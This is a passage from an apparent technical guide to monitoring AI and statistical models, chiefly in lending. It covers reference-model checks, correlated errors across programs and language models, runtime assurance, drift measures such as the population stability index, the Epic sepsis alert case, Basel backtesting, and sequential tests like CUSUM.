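How much the objection matters depends on what the lender does when the two models disagree. Suppose the AI makes the right approve-or-reject decision for 900 of 1,000 applicants and the reference model for 880. They disagree on 60 applicants, and the AI is right on 40 of those and the reference model on 20. If the lender always follows the reference model when they disagree, the total falls to 880. If an officer reviews the 60 cases and gets 50 right, it rises to 910. The alarms help find faults, because the AI is wrong in a third of these cases, compared with a tenth overall. But reviewing them improves on the AI alone only if the officer gets more than 40 of the 60 right.

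The usual reply to this objection is that the reference model only needs to catch gross errors. It can show that 25% is absurd for someone with a good income and a clean record without being precise enough to choose between 8.2% and 8.6%. The conformal range allows for small differences because its width is based on how far the AI's sound quotes normally differ from the formula's. Most of the AI's useful corrections are perhaps half a point, so they stay within an allowance of 1.3 points.

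*Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems* (Cox, Coutino and colleagues, 2023) describes a radar monitor built on this principle. The radar has no independent record of where its targets are, so it can't count its own false detections. Instead, the monitor uses a simple model to predict each position from the previous ones. Real targets follow fairly smooth paths, while false detections are scattered almost at random, so a detection far from the prediction is probably false. The simple model could not find a target in raw radar signals, but it can still check the detector's output. In a simulation with 1,000 detections, eight of them false, the monitor's estimate of the false detection rate settled at the true value of 0.8%. However, it needed about 800 detections to confirm with 95% confidence that the rate was below the permitted 1.8%, and until then it would have kept warning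 the operator about a detector that was working properly.

A range wide enough to allow the AI's useful corrections also lets moderate faults through, like the 7.1% quote that should have been 9.3%. The AI's sound decisions also differ most from the formula's for people like Upstart's borrowers with short credit histories. These borrowers would receive more than their share of the false alarms, and automatically replacing flagged decisions would deny them the cheaper loans that the better model had made possible.

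### When both models are wrong

In the example with 1,000 applicants, the AI made 100 wrong decisions, and only 20 of them raised an alarm. The reference model made the same mistake in the other 80. The number of faults a reference model can expose therefore depends on whether its errors are independent of the AI's.

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then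 ran all 27 on a million random cases.

The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

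Programs written by AI also tend to fail on the same cases. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs that AI coding agents had written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them.

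Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, average failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. Most of the benefit came from outvoting the worst programs. The least reliable single program failed 10,469 times, while the least reliable group of three failed 419 times. This fits the reply about gross errors, since comparing programs is a good way to find one that is badly wrong by itself, but a much worse way to find a mistake that several share.

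Language models also share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one 71-model leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice would give a third. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

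Adding more models of the same kind may achieve little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could still be wrong because the models that failed usually picked the same wrong option.

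A different kind of model can be more useful, even if it is less accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) concerns AI judges, models that compare two answers and choose the better one. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between models from a single company. The correlation was only 0.07 between those leading models and a group of less accurate ones with freely downloadable weights.

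Suppose a lender's AI and its reference model each make the wrong approve-or-reject decision for 500 of 10,000 applicants. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 25 applicants. With a correlation of 0.07, that number rises to about 58, and with a correlation of 0.42, to about 225. In that last case, comparing their decisions would miss 45% of the AI's errors. These correlations come from language models and may not apply to credit models. A lender can measure its own by taking the faulty decisions that its officers found by other means and counting how many the reference model also got wrong.

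A short formula for loan rates is very different from a language model, but both may rely on the same application form. If the form lists an applicant's $60,000 income as $90,000, both models will quote too low a rate, and their agreement will give the lender the false comfort that SR 11-7 warned about. The lender could take the formula's income figure from payroll records instead. This partly conflicts with the earlier advice to give both models the same facts. Sharing facts reduces false alarms but also creates more ways for the models to fail together. A reasonable compromise is to give them the same kinds of information from separate sources, where the lender can afford it.

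### Letting a simple system take over

In the arrangements described so far, the reference model only raises alarms, but safety engineers also build systems that act when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which uses two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects, and the crew can continue the flight and land using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Neither system has to work out which program is right, because its response is safe in either case.

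The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The complex controller runs the machine as long as the machine stays in a region from which the simple controller could still bring it to safety. The simple controller takes over near the edge of that region. Engineers call this type of design runtime assurance.

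For example, an AI might steer a warehouse robot at 4 metres per second. The simple controller only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared, so the robot needs 4 metres to stop (4² ÷ (2 × 2)). If switching to this controller takes a tenth of a second, the robot travels another 0.4 metres. The engineer might therefore make the brakes take over whenever an obstacle is within 5 metres, which leaves some margin for sensor errors. A limit of 3 metres would be too short, because the robot could no longer stop in time.

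This design largely avoids the objection from disagreement, because the switch checks only the robot's position and speed, not whether the two controllers would make the same move. The braking controller would be a hopeless reference model, since its moves would almost never match the AI's. With the switch, the AI can take any route, including ones that no simple program would find, until the robot gets too close to something.

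The design works only if engineers can define the safe region and the monitor can detect whether the machine is in it. Cox and colleagues, whose radar monitor informs an operator but doesn't take control, give designers a series of questions about the second requirement. The first is whether the system can measure the required property directly while it runs. If it can't, the next is whether a substitute measurement might provide an estimate, as the smoothness of the target's path did for false detections. If not, the last is whether there is an observable sign that the property no longer holds. If there is none, they conclude that the designer has to change the system so that the monitor gets the data it needs.

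Finance meets these conditions only in part. A bank might let an AI trade freely as long as selling the whole portfolio within a day would lose no more than $5 million. Above that limit, a simple program would stop buying and start selling. But the bank has to estimate the loss from past prices, whereas the robot's stopping distance can be calculated from physics and a test of the brakes. In a panic there may be few buyers, and the same sale could lose $12 million, so the bank would find out that its safe region was wrong just when it needed the fallback.

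For a single loan, the range of 6.9% to 9.5% shows only which quotes are usual, not which are safe. The reference model isn't always a safe fallback either, since it would offer 8.2% to the applicant with three missed card payments. The lender can define some firmer limits, such as the legal cap or a maximum share of income that can go to repayments. Its nearest equivalent to the red signal is to hold the quote for an officer, which usually only delays the applicant.

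## Past behaviour as the yardstick: detecting drift

A lender that has no reference model can take its expected range from a historical baseline, such as last year's applications and quotes. The monitor then looks for drift, a change over time in the inputs, the outputs, or the relation between inputs and outcomes. A single application can't show that a population has changed, so drift checks are almost always batch checks.

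### Three kinds of drift

Suppose the share of self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 25%, while the risk of each kind of applicant stays the same. This is a change in the inputs, which engineers call data drift or covariate shift. The lender can see it on the application forms straight away.

The mix of outcomes can also change. For example, more borrowers may default, while defaulters and repayers each have the same characteristics as before. The lender needs outcomes to measure this change, because the inputs shift only slightly. Suppose 60% of defaulters had a low credit score when they applied, compared with 20% of those who repaid. If the default rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the share of borrowers with low scores rises only from 21.6% to 23.2%.

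In the third case, concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so the same facts about an applicant indicate a different risk. After a sharp rise in rents, tenants who earn $40,000 might default 9% of the time instead of 5%. Their forms look the same as before, so the lender can't detect the change without data on outcomes or outside knowledge, such as news about rents. Nigenda and colleagues note that such relations change especially fast in fraud, spam and phishing, where people adapt to the model.

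Outputs are visible immediately, but they add limited information beyond what the inputs show. An unaltered conventional pricing model gives the same quote for the same application, so its quotes drift only when its inputs do. If the quotes drift and the inputs don't, somebody has probably changed the system, as with the update that added 0.6 points to every rate.

### The population stability index

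Banks most often measure drift with the population stability index, which Edward Lewis named and popularised in a 1994 book on credit scoring. The lender sorts applicants into groups, often by predicted risk, and compares each group's current share, p, with its share in the baseline, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

The sum runs over all the groups. The two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one group's share cannot cancel a fall in another's. The index is zero if no share has changed.

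| Risk group | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |

The total is about 0.063. Under Lewis's limits, a value below 0.10 requires no action, one from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the bank has to rebuild its model. This population therefore counts as stable, although the riskiest group has grown by half. If the three groups default at rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, the lender should now expect 53 defaults per 1,000 loans instead of 45.

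### Why fixed limits have no fixed false alarm rate

Two samples from the same population almost never match exactly, so the population stability index is almost always above zero, even when nothing has changed. The size of this excess depends on the sample sizes and the number of groups. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that banks use the customary limits without considering how often they lead to false alarms or missed changes.

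Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the formula that connects them. When there is no real change, the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/m + 1/n), where B is the number of groups and m and n are the numbers of applicants in the two samples. The average of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so ten groups and two samples of 200 give an average index of 9 × (1/200 + 1/200), or 0.09. They checked the formula on 10,000 simulated pairs of larger samples and found an average index of 0.0183, close to the predicted 0.0180.

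For ten groups and no real change, the formula gives these results:

| Applicants in each sample | Average index | Chance of exceeding 0.10 | Limit that would give 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.3% | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | About 1 in 10 million | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | Practically zero | 0.0034 |

A small lender that uses the 0.10 limit will therefore repeatedly investigate false alarms, while a large one will rarely get one but may miss real changes. Karasan and Hekimoğlu also simulated a real shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. With a limit set for 5% false alarms, the index detected the shift 32% of the time in samples of 200 and 96% of the time in samples of 1,000. In very large samples, the index for this shift settles at about 0.06, so a lender using the 0.10 limit would call the data stable.

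Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, simulated the higher limit of 0.25, above which a model is supposed to be rebuilt, using ten groups and a baseline they treated as exactly known. With 50 borrowers and no change in the population, the index exceeded the limit 24% of the time. After a moderate change, which would give an index of 0.10 in an infinitely large sample, it exceeded the limit in 55% of samples of 50 borrowers but only 0.03% of samples of 500. The large-sample result is arguably right, since an index of 0.10 is supposed to prompt an investigation, not a rebuild. The small-sample results are a problem because a bank shouldn't replace a model just because it has few customers.

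The problem gets worse when a lender watches many variables. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five drift detectors for 30 simulated days on census data with 14 variables and no drift. With a limit of 0.2, the stability index raised alarms on all 30 days when each daily batch had 50 records, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two days with 200. The chi-square formula predicts only about seven days of alarms with 100 records. Nearly empty groups probably explain much of the gap, because the logarithm becomes very large in magnitude as a share approaches zero.

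### How big a change matters

A lender could fix the false alarm rate by using the limits in the last column of the table, but with large samples it would get alarms about real changes that are too small to matter. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 100,000 customers in each of two samples. The share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%, a change for which few lenders would rebuild a model. Yet under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, chance would produce a gap this large only 0.15% of the time.

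The review also tests several measures on simulated populations of 10,000 customers with ten attributes. In one population, customers had made fewer credit enquiries but held more cards with other providers, and these changes offset each other. Average default risk fell only from 9.92% to 9.69%, while the index for credit cards reached 0.20.

In another population, six attributes shifted by five percentage points each, and average risk rose to 10.67%, adding about 75 defaults among 10,000 customers. The index stayed below 0.025 for all six. Only the outstanding balance exceeded the limit, although its distribution hadn't changed. One of its groups was empty in the baseline but had a few customers in the new sample, which made the index infinite. A bank following the usual rule would therefore have investigated the wrong attribute.

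Du Pisanie and colleagues propose two replacements that do not depend on sample size. The first, the overlap, is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each group. For the lender's three groups it is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90%, so 10% of applicants have moved to a different group. The second, an average effect size, divides each group's change by √(q(1 − q)) and weights the result by q. For the same lender it is 0.15, above the suggested limit of 0.1, so it would flag a change that counted as stable under the stability index. But in the population where six attributes shifted, a limit of 0.1 missed several of the changes, and the reviewers had to lower it to 0.05 to find them all.

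Potgieter and colleagues ask the bank to state in advance how far any group's share may move. They show that the default rate can then change by at most this tolerance multiplied by the sum of the groups' default rates. With rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, the sum is 17%, so if a lender allows each share to move by five percentage points, its default rate can change by at most 0.85 percentage points.

Their recommended settings partly undo this advantage because they tie the tolerance to sampling error. With 50 borrowers in five groups, a warning is triggered by a shift equivalent to about two borrowers per group. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 groups, the threshold is about 15 borrowers per group, or 0.15% of the portfolio. A large bank would probably do better to base its tolerance on how much the change would cost.

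None of the measures in the review shows how a shift affects the model's overall predictions. A lender can get some idea of this by tracking the average predicted default rate alongside the individual attributes. The average would have shown the rise to 10.67%, and the attributes the changes that cancelled out.

### Testing many variables together

Checking one variable at a time can miss a change in how variables combine. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have high incomes and half want large loans. In the baseline, 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners want large loans. Now the figure is 50% for both groups. The distributions of income and loan size are unchanged, so the stability index is zero for each. But low earners who want large loans have gone from 10% of applicants to 25%.

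A classifier two-sample test can find this. The lender takes 2,000 old applications and 2,000 new ones, labels them "old" and "new", and trains a classifier on half of each set to tell them apart. It then tests the classifier on the other 2,000. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess and will be right about 50% of the time. The lender can set the limit at 51.8%, which chance alone would exceed in only about one test in 20. In the example, the best classifier would call an application "new" if a low earner wants a large loan or a high earner wants a small one, and it would be right 65% of the time.

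The classifier must be able to use such combinations. Plain logistic regression would do no better than guessing here, because it adds up a separate effect for each variable. Singh used logistic regression in the classifier test and raised an alarm when its AUC, a measure of how well it separates old from new, reached 0.6. The test gave false alarms on three of 30 days with batches of 50 and almost none with batches above 200, so a fixed AUC limit has the same weakness as a fixed limit on the stability index. It detected at most 46% of the days with drift, compared with up to 90% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. But this comparison favours tests of single variables, because the only drift in the experiment was a change in people's ages.

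In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to detect shifts in several datasets. The most successful approach used an already trained classifier to reduce the data to fewer variables, then compared the old data with the new. They also found that classifiers trained to tell old data from new help people understand what has changed and whether it is harmful, because people can look at the cases the classifier most confidently labels as new.

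*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) argues for tests whose false alarm rate the operator knows in advance. It criticises classifier tests for giving a yes or no without estimating the size of the change. A lender could reasonably use both a classifier to find unexpected combinations and an overlap measure to judge the size of the change.

### Looking only for harmful drift

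Since many changes do no damage, researchers have tried to build monitors that raise an alarm only when a model's accuracy falls, which first requires a definition of harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data, counts a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than sampling error can explain at 95% confidence. For 1,280 cases, the limit is 4.8 percentage points. Four times as many cases would halve it to 2.4. Because the definition is statistical, a four-point drop measured on 1,280 cases could cost a lender a lot of money and still count as benign.

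Researchers can measure such drops because their test data include outcomes, but the monitors don't have that information. One approach is to estimate errors with a second model. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method of this kind by Amoukou and colleagues. As a simplified example, suppose a lender trains a second model to mark the applicants whose risk its AI is likely to misjudge. On old loans, the second model marked 10% of applicants, and the AI was wrong about 25% of those and 5% of the rest, so its overall error rate was 7%. If the second model marks 30% of this month's applicants, the estimated error rate rises to 11% and the monitor raises an alarm. If new applicants are easier to judge, the estimate falls and the monitor raises no alarm, even if the inputs have drifted a lot.

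Another approach measures disagreement among models. The lender finds other models that fit the old loans about as well as its AI does, and counts how often their decisions differ from the AI's on new applicants. If the rate rises from, say, 6% on old loans to 15% on new applicants, the old loans don't determine the right answer for many of the new applicants, and the AI's decisions about them are partly guesses. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) develops a monitor on this principle, called D3M, which provably can detect deterioration from a limited number of cases, under certain assumptions about how the data change.

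Both approaches rely on old loans to find where the AI goes wrong. If tenants start to default more often, the error model will keep using outdated error rates, and the rival models' predictions will still match the AI's because they all learned the old relation between renting and default.

Drift can also come from a fault in the data, in which case the right response is to repair the data. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new credit provider that checks everybody's record for a marketing campaign. Each person gains a credit enquiry, so the scorecard rates them as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. If enquiries had increased because people were short of money, the higher risk estimates could have been correct, but the stability index would have been the same.

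Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues try to separate the two causes in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). They reproduce the observed changes in the population and in the data pipeline on old cases with known outcomes, then measure the model's performance. This lets them estimate the model's current accuracy and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. For the lender, this could mean adding one enquiry to every old application and checking how many decisions get worse.

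*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm as an excessive rise in the model's average loss over time above its loss under normal conditions. Its method limits the probability of a false alarm. Prediction-powered methods generally combine a small number of known outcomes with a model's predictions for the remaining cases. A lender that can obtain even a few early outcomes may therefore be able to monitor its model better than it could with none.

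### Fixed and rolling baselines

All these methods compare the present with some earlier period, and the choice of period affects what they can find. A fixed baseline, such as the data used to train the AI, becomes outdated. If market interest rates rise by two percentage points, the AI should quote higher rates. A monitor that compares them with rates from before the rise will raise an alarm every month until somebody replaces the baseline, and staff will probably stop reading the alarms long before that.

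A rolling baseline, such as the previous three months, updates automatically, but it also adjusts to slow deterioration. Suppose a fault raises the average quote by 0.05 points a month, and the lender allows a difference of 0.2 points from the baseline. The average of the previous three months is never more than 0.1 points below the current month's, so the monitor raises no alarm. After two years, borrowers are paying 1.2 points too much. A fixed baseline would trigger an alarm in the fifth month. So would a rolling baseline of twelve months, because its average lags further behind. A longer window helps, but a slower fault could still go undetected.

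A lender can keep both a rolling baseline, which shows sudden changes, and a fixed one, which shows how far the system has moved in total. The lender should replace the fixed baseline only after someone has explained why the two differ. Otherwise, a faulty period could become the new standard. The lender can also track a quantity whose baseline is less likely to go out of date. For example, the gap between the quoted rate and the market rate should stay fairly steady when market rates rise, so a baseline for the gap will last longer than one for the quoted rate.

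### Sepsis alerts in the 2020 pandemic

Hospitals faced severe drift in the spring of 2020. Many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health records company Epic Systems, to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them.

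Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case:

| Weeks after the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
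| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left fewer patients who were relatively well. But even if the patients who stayed away would have raised no alerts and nothing else had changed, the earlier 953 alerts among the 6,634 remaining patients would be only 14%. The remaining patients must therefore also have been triggering more alerts.

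It is less clear whether the extra alerts were wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, called them spurious and said the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, because COVID-19 also causes fever, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They noted that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched, and that many hospitals' procedures for responding to sepsis assume a bacterial infection.

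A simple drift monitor could have helped. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 9% and 10%. A monitor that used those weeks as a fixed baseline would have raised an alarm by the second week, when the share reached 15%. A monitor that compared each week with the one before would also have detected the rise, but by the fifth week, when the number of alerts was highest, it would have treated 23% as normal. Neither monitor could have shown whether more patients had sepsis or the model was misclassifying patients with COVID-19.

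Later studies cast doubt on the period before the pandemic too. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which looks back at the case, reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but only 53% of the time on data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. In practice, it had learned to detect that clinicians already suspected sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the original version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Half of the alerts gave no advance warning. The steady 9% before the pandemic therefore showed that the model was behaving consistently, but was little evidence of whether it predicted sepsis well.

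Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, and it did better than the first version in all four. But it still raised many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy its limits from another. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

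### Drift without harm and harm without drift

Large changes in the inputs can improve a model's results. In one test in *When to Trust a PFN*, a model learned from men's census records and then predicted women's incomes. Any drift detector should flag that difference, yet accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points, apparently because women's incomes in the 1994 data were easier to predict. A lender that automatically switched off its AI after any drift alarm would have stopped using a model that was working better than before.

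The opposite case, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same, is more dangerous. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that monitoring inputs then gives no signal at all. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, suggest testing a model's vulnerability to such changes before deployment. They simulated the causes and effects in survey data about mental health in the technology industry, then weakened or strengthened one relation at a time to find the point at which a classifier's performance fell below an acceptable level. The tests exposed weaknesses that standard statistical monitors did not detect.

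A lender could use such a simulation to estimate how far tenants' default rate would have to rise, perhaps from 5% to 8%, before its prices no longer covered the losses. The lender would then know which group to watch most closely, but not when the rise had happened. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that a loss of accuracy cannot be measured without outcomes unless one makes further assumptions. If tenants' applications look the same as last year's, the first direct evidence of a rise would be missed payments.

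## Checking against outcomes that arrive late

Outcomes are easiest to check on a bank's trading desk, where the result of each forecast is known within a day. The forecast is the value-at-risk, the loss that the desk should exceed on only 1% of days. If the forecast is $10 million and the desk loses $12 million, the day counts as an exception. Banks back-test by counting the exceptions over a period to evaluate the model rather than any single forecast, as SR 11-7 also recommended.

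### The traffic-light rule

*Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), by the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, explains how to interpret the count. Every quarter, the bank counts the exceptions from the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (now called amber), and ten or more in the red zone. Under the committee's current rules, *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a multiplier that helps set the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 at ten.

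The same guidance gives the chance that models of different quality end the year in the green zone, if each day is independent of the others:

| Share of days with a loss above the forecast | Average exceptions in 250 days | Chance of staying green |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

A correct model therefore leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time, while a model with exceptions on 2% of days, twice the permitted rate, stays there 44% of the time. Moving the limit reduces one error but increases the other. If supervisors rejected models at seven exceptions instead of five, they would reject only 1.4% of correct models but accept 76% of models with the 2% rate. For this reason, the Basel Committee rejected a single limit. Before acting on a result in the amber zone, supervisors should encourage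 the bank to present more information about its model.

A year is too short. A supervisor would need roughly 1,500 trading days, or six years, and a limit of 22 exceptions to bring both errors down to about 5%. Few trading models or markets stay the same for that long.

The number of exceptions matters because days without one add little information. A lender that expects 40 defaults among 1,000 borrowers has more events to work with, but still not many. The count would usually vary by chance between 28 and 52. If the true risk rose by a quarter, to 50 defaults per 1,000, the count would still fall in that range about 65% of the time.

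### Waiting for loans to fail

Lenders also have to wait. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and judges each by whether the borrower defaults in the first year. If a fault enters the pricing AI in January, the results for that month's loans are complete only the following January, after the faulty AI has priced another 11,000 loans. If the lender counts defaults before the year is up, it has to compare loans of the same age, because newer loans have had less time to default and will look safer than they are.

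Early-warning measures help estimate outcomes before they arrive. Suppose 6% of past borrowers were at least 30 days late with a payment in their first six months, and half of those defaulted within the year. Another 1% of all borrowers defaulted without being late in the first six months, so the overall default rate was 4%. If 9% of new borrowers are late in their first six months, the lender can expect a default rate of about 5.5%, six months before the year's outcomes are known.

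That estimate assumes that late payers still default half the time. If the lender lets borrowers skip payments during a recession, nobody will be late, although their finances may be worse. A failure in the bank's payment system could make borrowers late even if their finances haven't changed. An early-warning measure can therefore be a reason to investigate or slow down lending before the final outcomes arrive, but it can't replace those outcomes as a measure of how accurate the model was.

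### Applicants without outcomes

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose an update makes the lender's AI reject all self-employed applicants, who used to default slightly more often than employees. The default rate among the remaining borrowers falls from 4.0% to 3.8%. An outcome check would then show an improvement, although the lender is turning away many people who would have repaid.

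The lender can get some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the applicants its AI would reject. If it approves 200 people with a 12% risk of default and loses $10,000 on each default, it should expect losses of $240,000, less the interest from the 176 who repay. It would probably sample only applicants just below the cut-off, which leaves the rest untested. A cheaper option is to look up how rejected applicants fared with other lenders, as Di Maggio and colleagues did for Upstart, but those lenders may have charged different rates.

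### Decisions that change their own outcomes

The applicant whom the AI quoted 11.0% instead of 8.2% would pay about $27 more a month. The extra cost will cause a few borrowers in this position to default. The lender's records will then show that people with high rates default more often, which will seem to confirm that the AI was right to charge them more.

Interventions can also make a good prediction look wrong. Suppose a model predicts that 20 of 100 borrowers will default, and staff offer all 100 lower payments. If only 8 default, either the model overestimated the risk or the offers worked. To find out, the lender would have to withhold the offer from a random group, some of whom would default as a result.

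Trading desks have a similar problem. Traders buy and sell during the day, so the day's result reflects more than the portfolio the model measured. The Basel Committee therefore requires banks to calculate a second, hypothetical result, the profit or loss if the positions had not changed. The bank counts exceptions under both results and uses the higher number. Banks can calculate the hypothetical result because they know how market prices moved, but a lender has no comparable way to calculate whether a particular borrower would have repaid at 8.2%.

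### Why repeated tests raise more false alarms

Since outcomes arrive a few at a time, a lender will want to retest its model every month. But each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test has a false alarm rate of 5% and the lender repeats it on 36 independent months of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Xu (2026) simulated loan monitoring in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, and in 82% to 86% of runs, at least one of 36 monthly 95% confidence intervals missed the true value. The traffic-light rule has this weakness too. Even if supervisors applied it only once a year, a correct model would have a 43% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in five years.

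The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of the 36 uses a limit of 0.14%. In Xu's simulations, this brought the overall error rate back to about 5% but made the intervals roughly half to two thirds wider, so a real fault would have to be larger to be detected. The lender must also decide in advance how many tests it will run, which is awkward for a model with no planned end date.

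### Adding up small excesses

Separate monthly tests also waste information, because a run of slightly bad months is more worrying than any one of them. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Suppose 1,000 loans complete their first year each month. The lender expects 40 defaults and wants to detect a rise to 50. It subtracts 45, the midpoint, from each month's defaults and adds the result to the total, which it resets to zero whenever it would become negative:

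S(this month) = max(0, S(last month) + defaults − 45)

The lender sets the alarm to go off when the total exceeds 15.

| Month | Defaults | Defaults minus 45 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 51 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 49 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 52 | 7 | 17 |

The alarm goes off in the fourth month, although no month was outside the range of 28 to 52. With these settings, the lender would get a false alarm roughly once every 15 years on average, and would detect a rise to 50 defaults after about four months of results. Because the results are a year old, the lender would detect the rise about 16 months after the fault began.

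The usual CUSUM guarantee is about the average time between false alarms. It doesn't limit the chance of ever having one, and a lender that runs the test long enough will eventually get a false alarm.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

Anytime-valid tests do limit that chance, however often the lender checks and whenever it stops. They treat the monitor as a gambler who bets against the model. Suppose the model predicts that at most 4% of borrowers will default. The gambler starts with $1 and bets the whole balance on each loan in turn. A default doubles the balance, and a repayment reduces it to 95.8% of what it was. If the default rate really is 4%, the bet is fair, because 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 ≈ 1.

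After 100 loans with four defaults, the gambler has about $0.27. With eight defaults, the gambler would have about $5.10. The monitor raises an alarm at $20. If the model is right, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, many gamblers who each started with $1 and stopped at $20 would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

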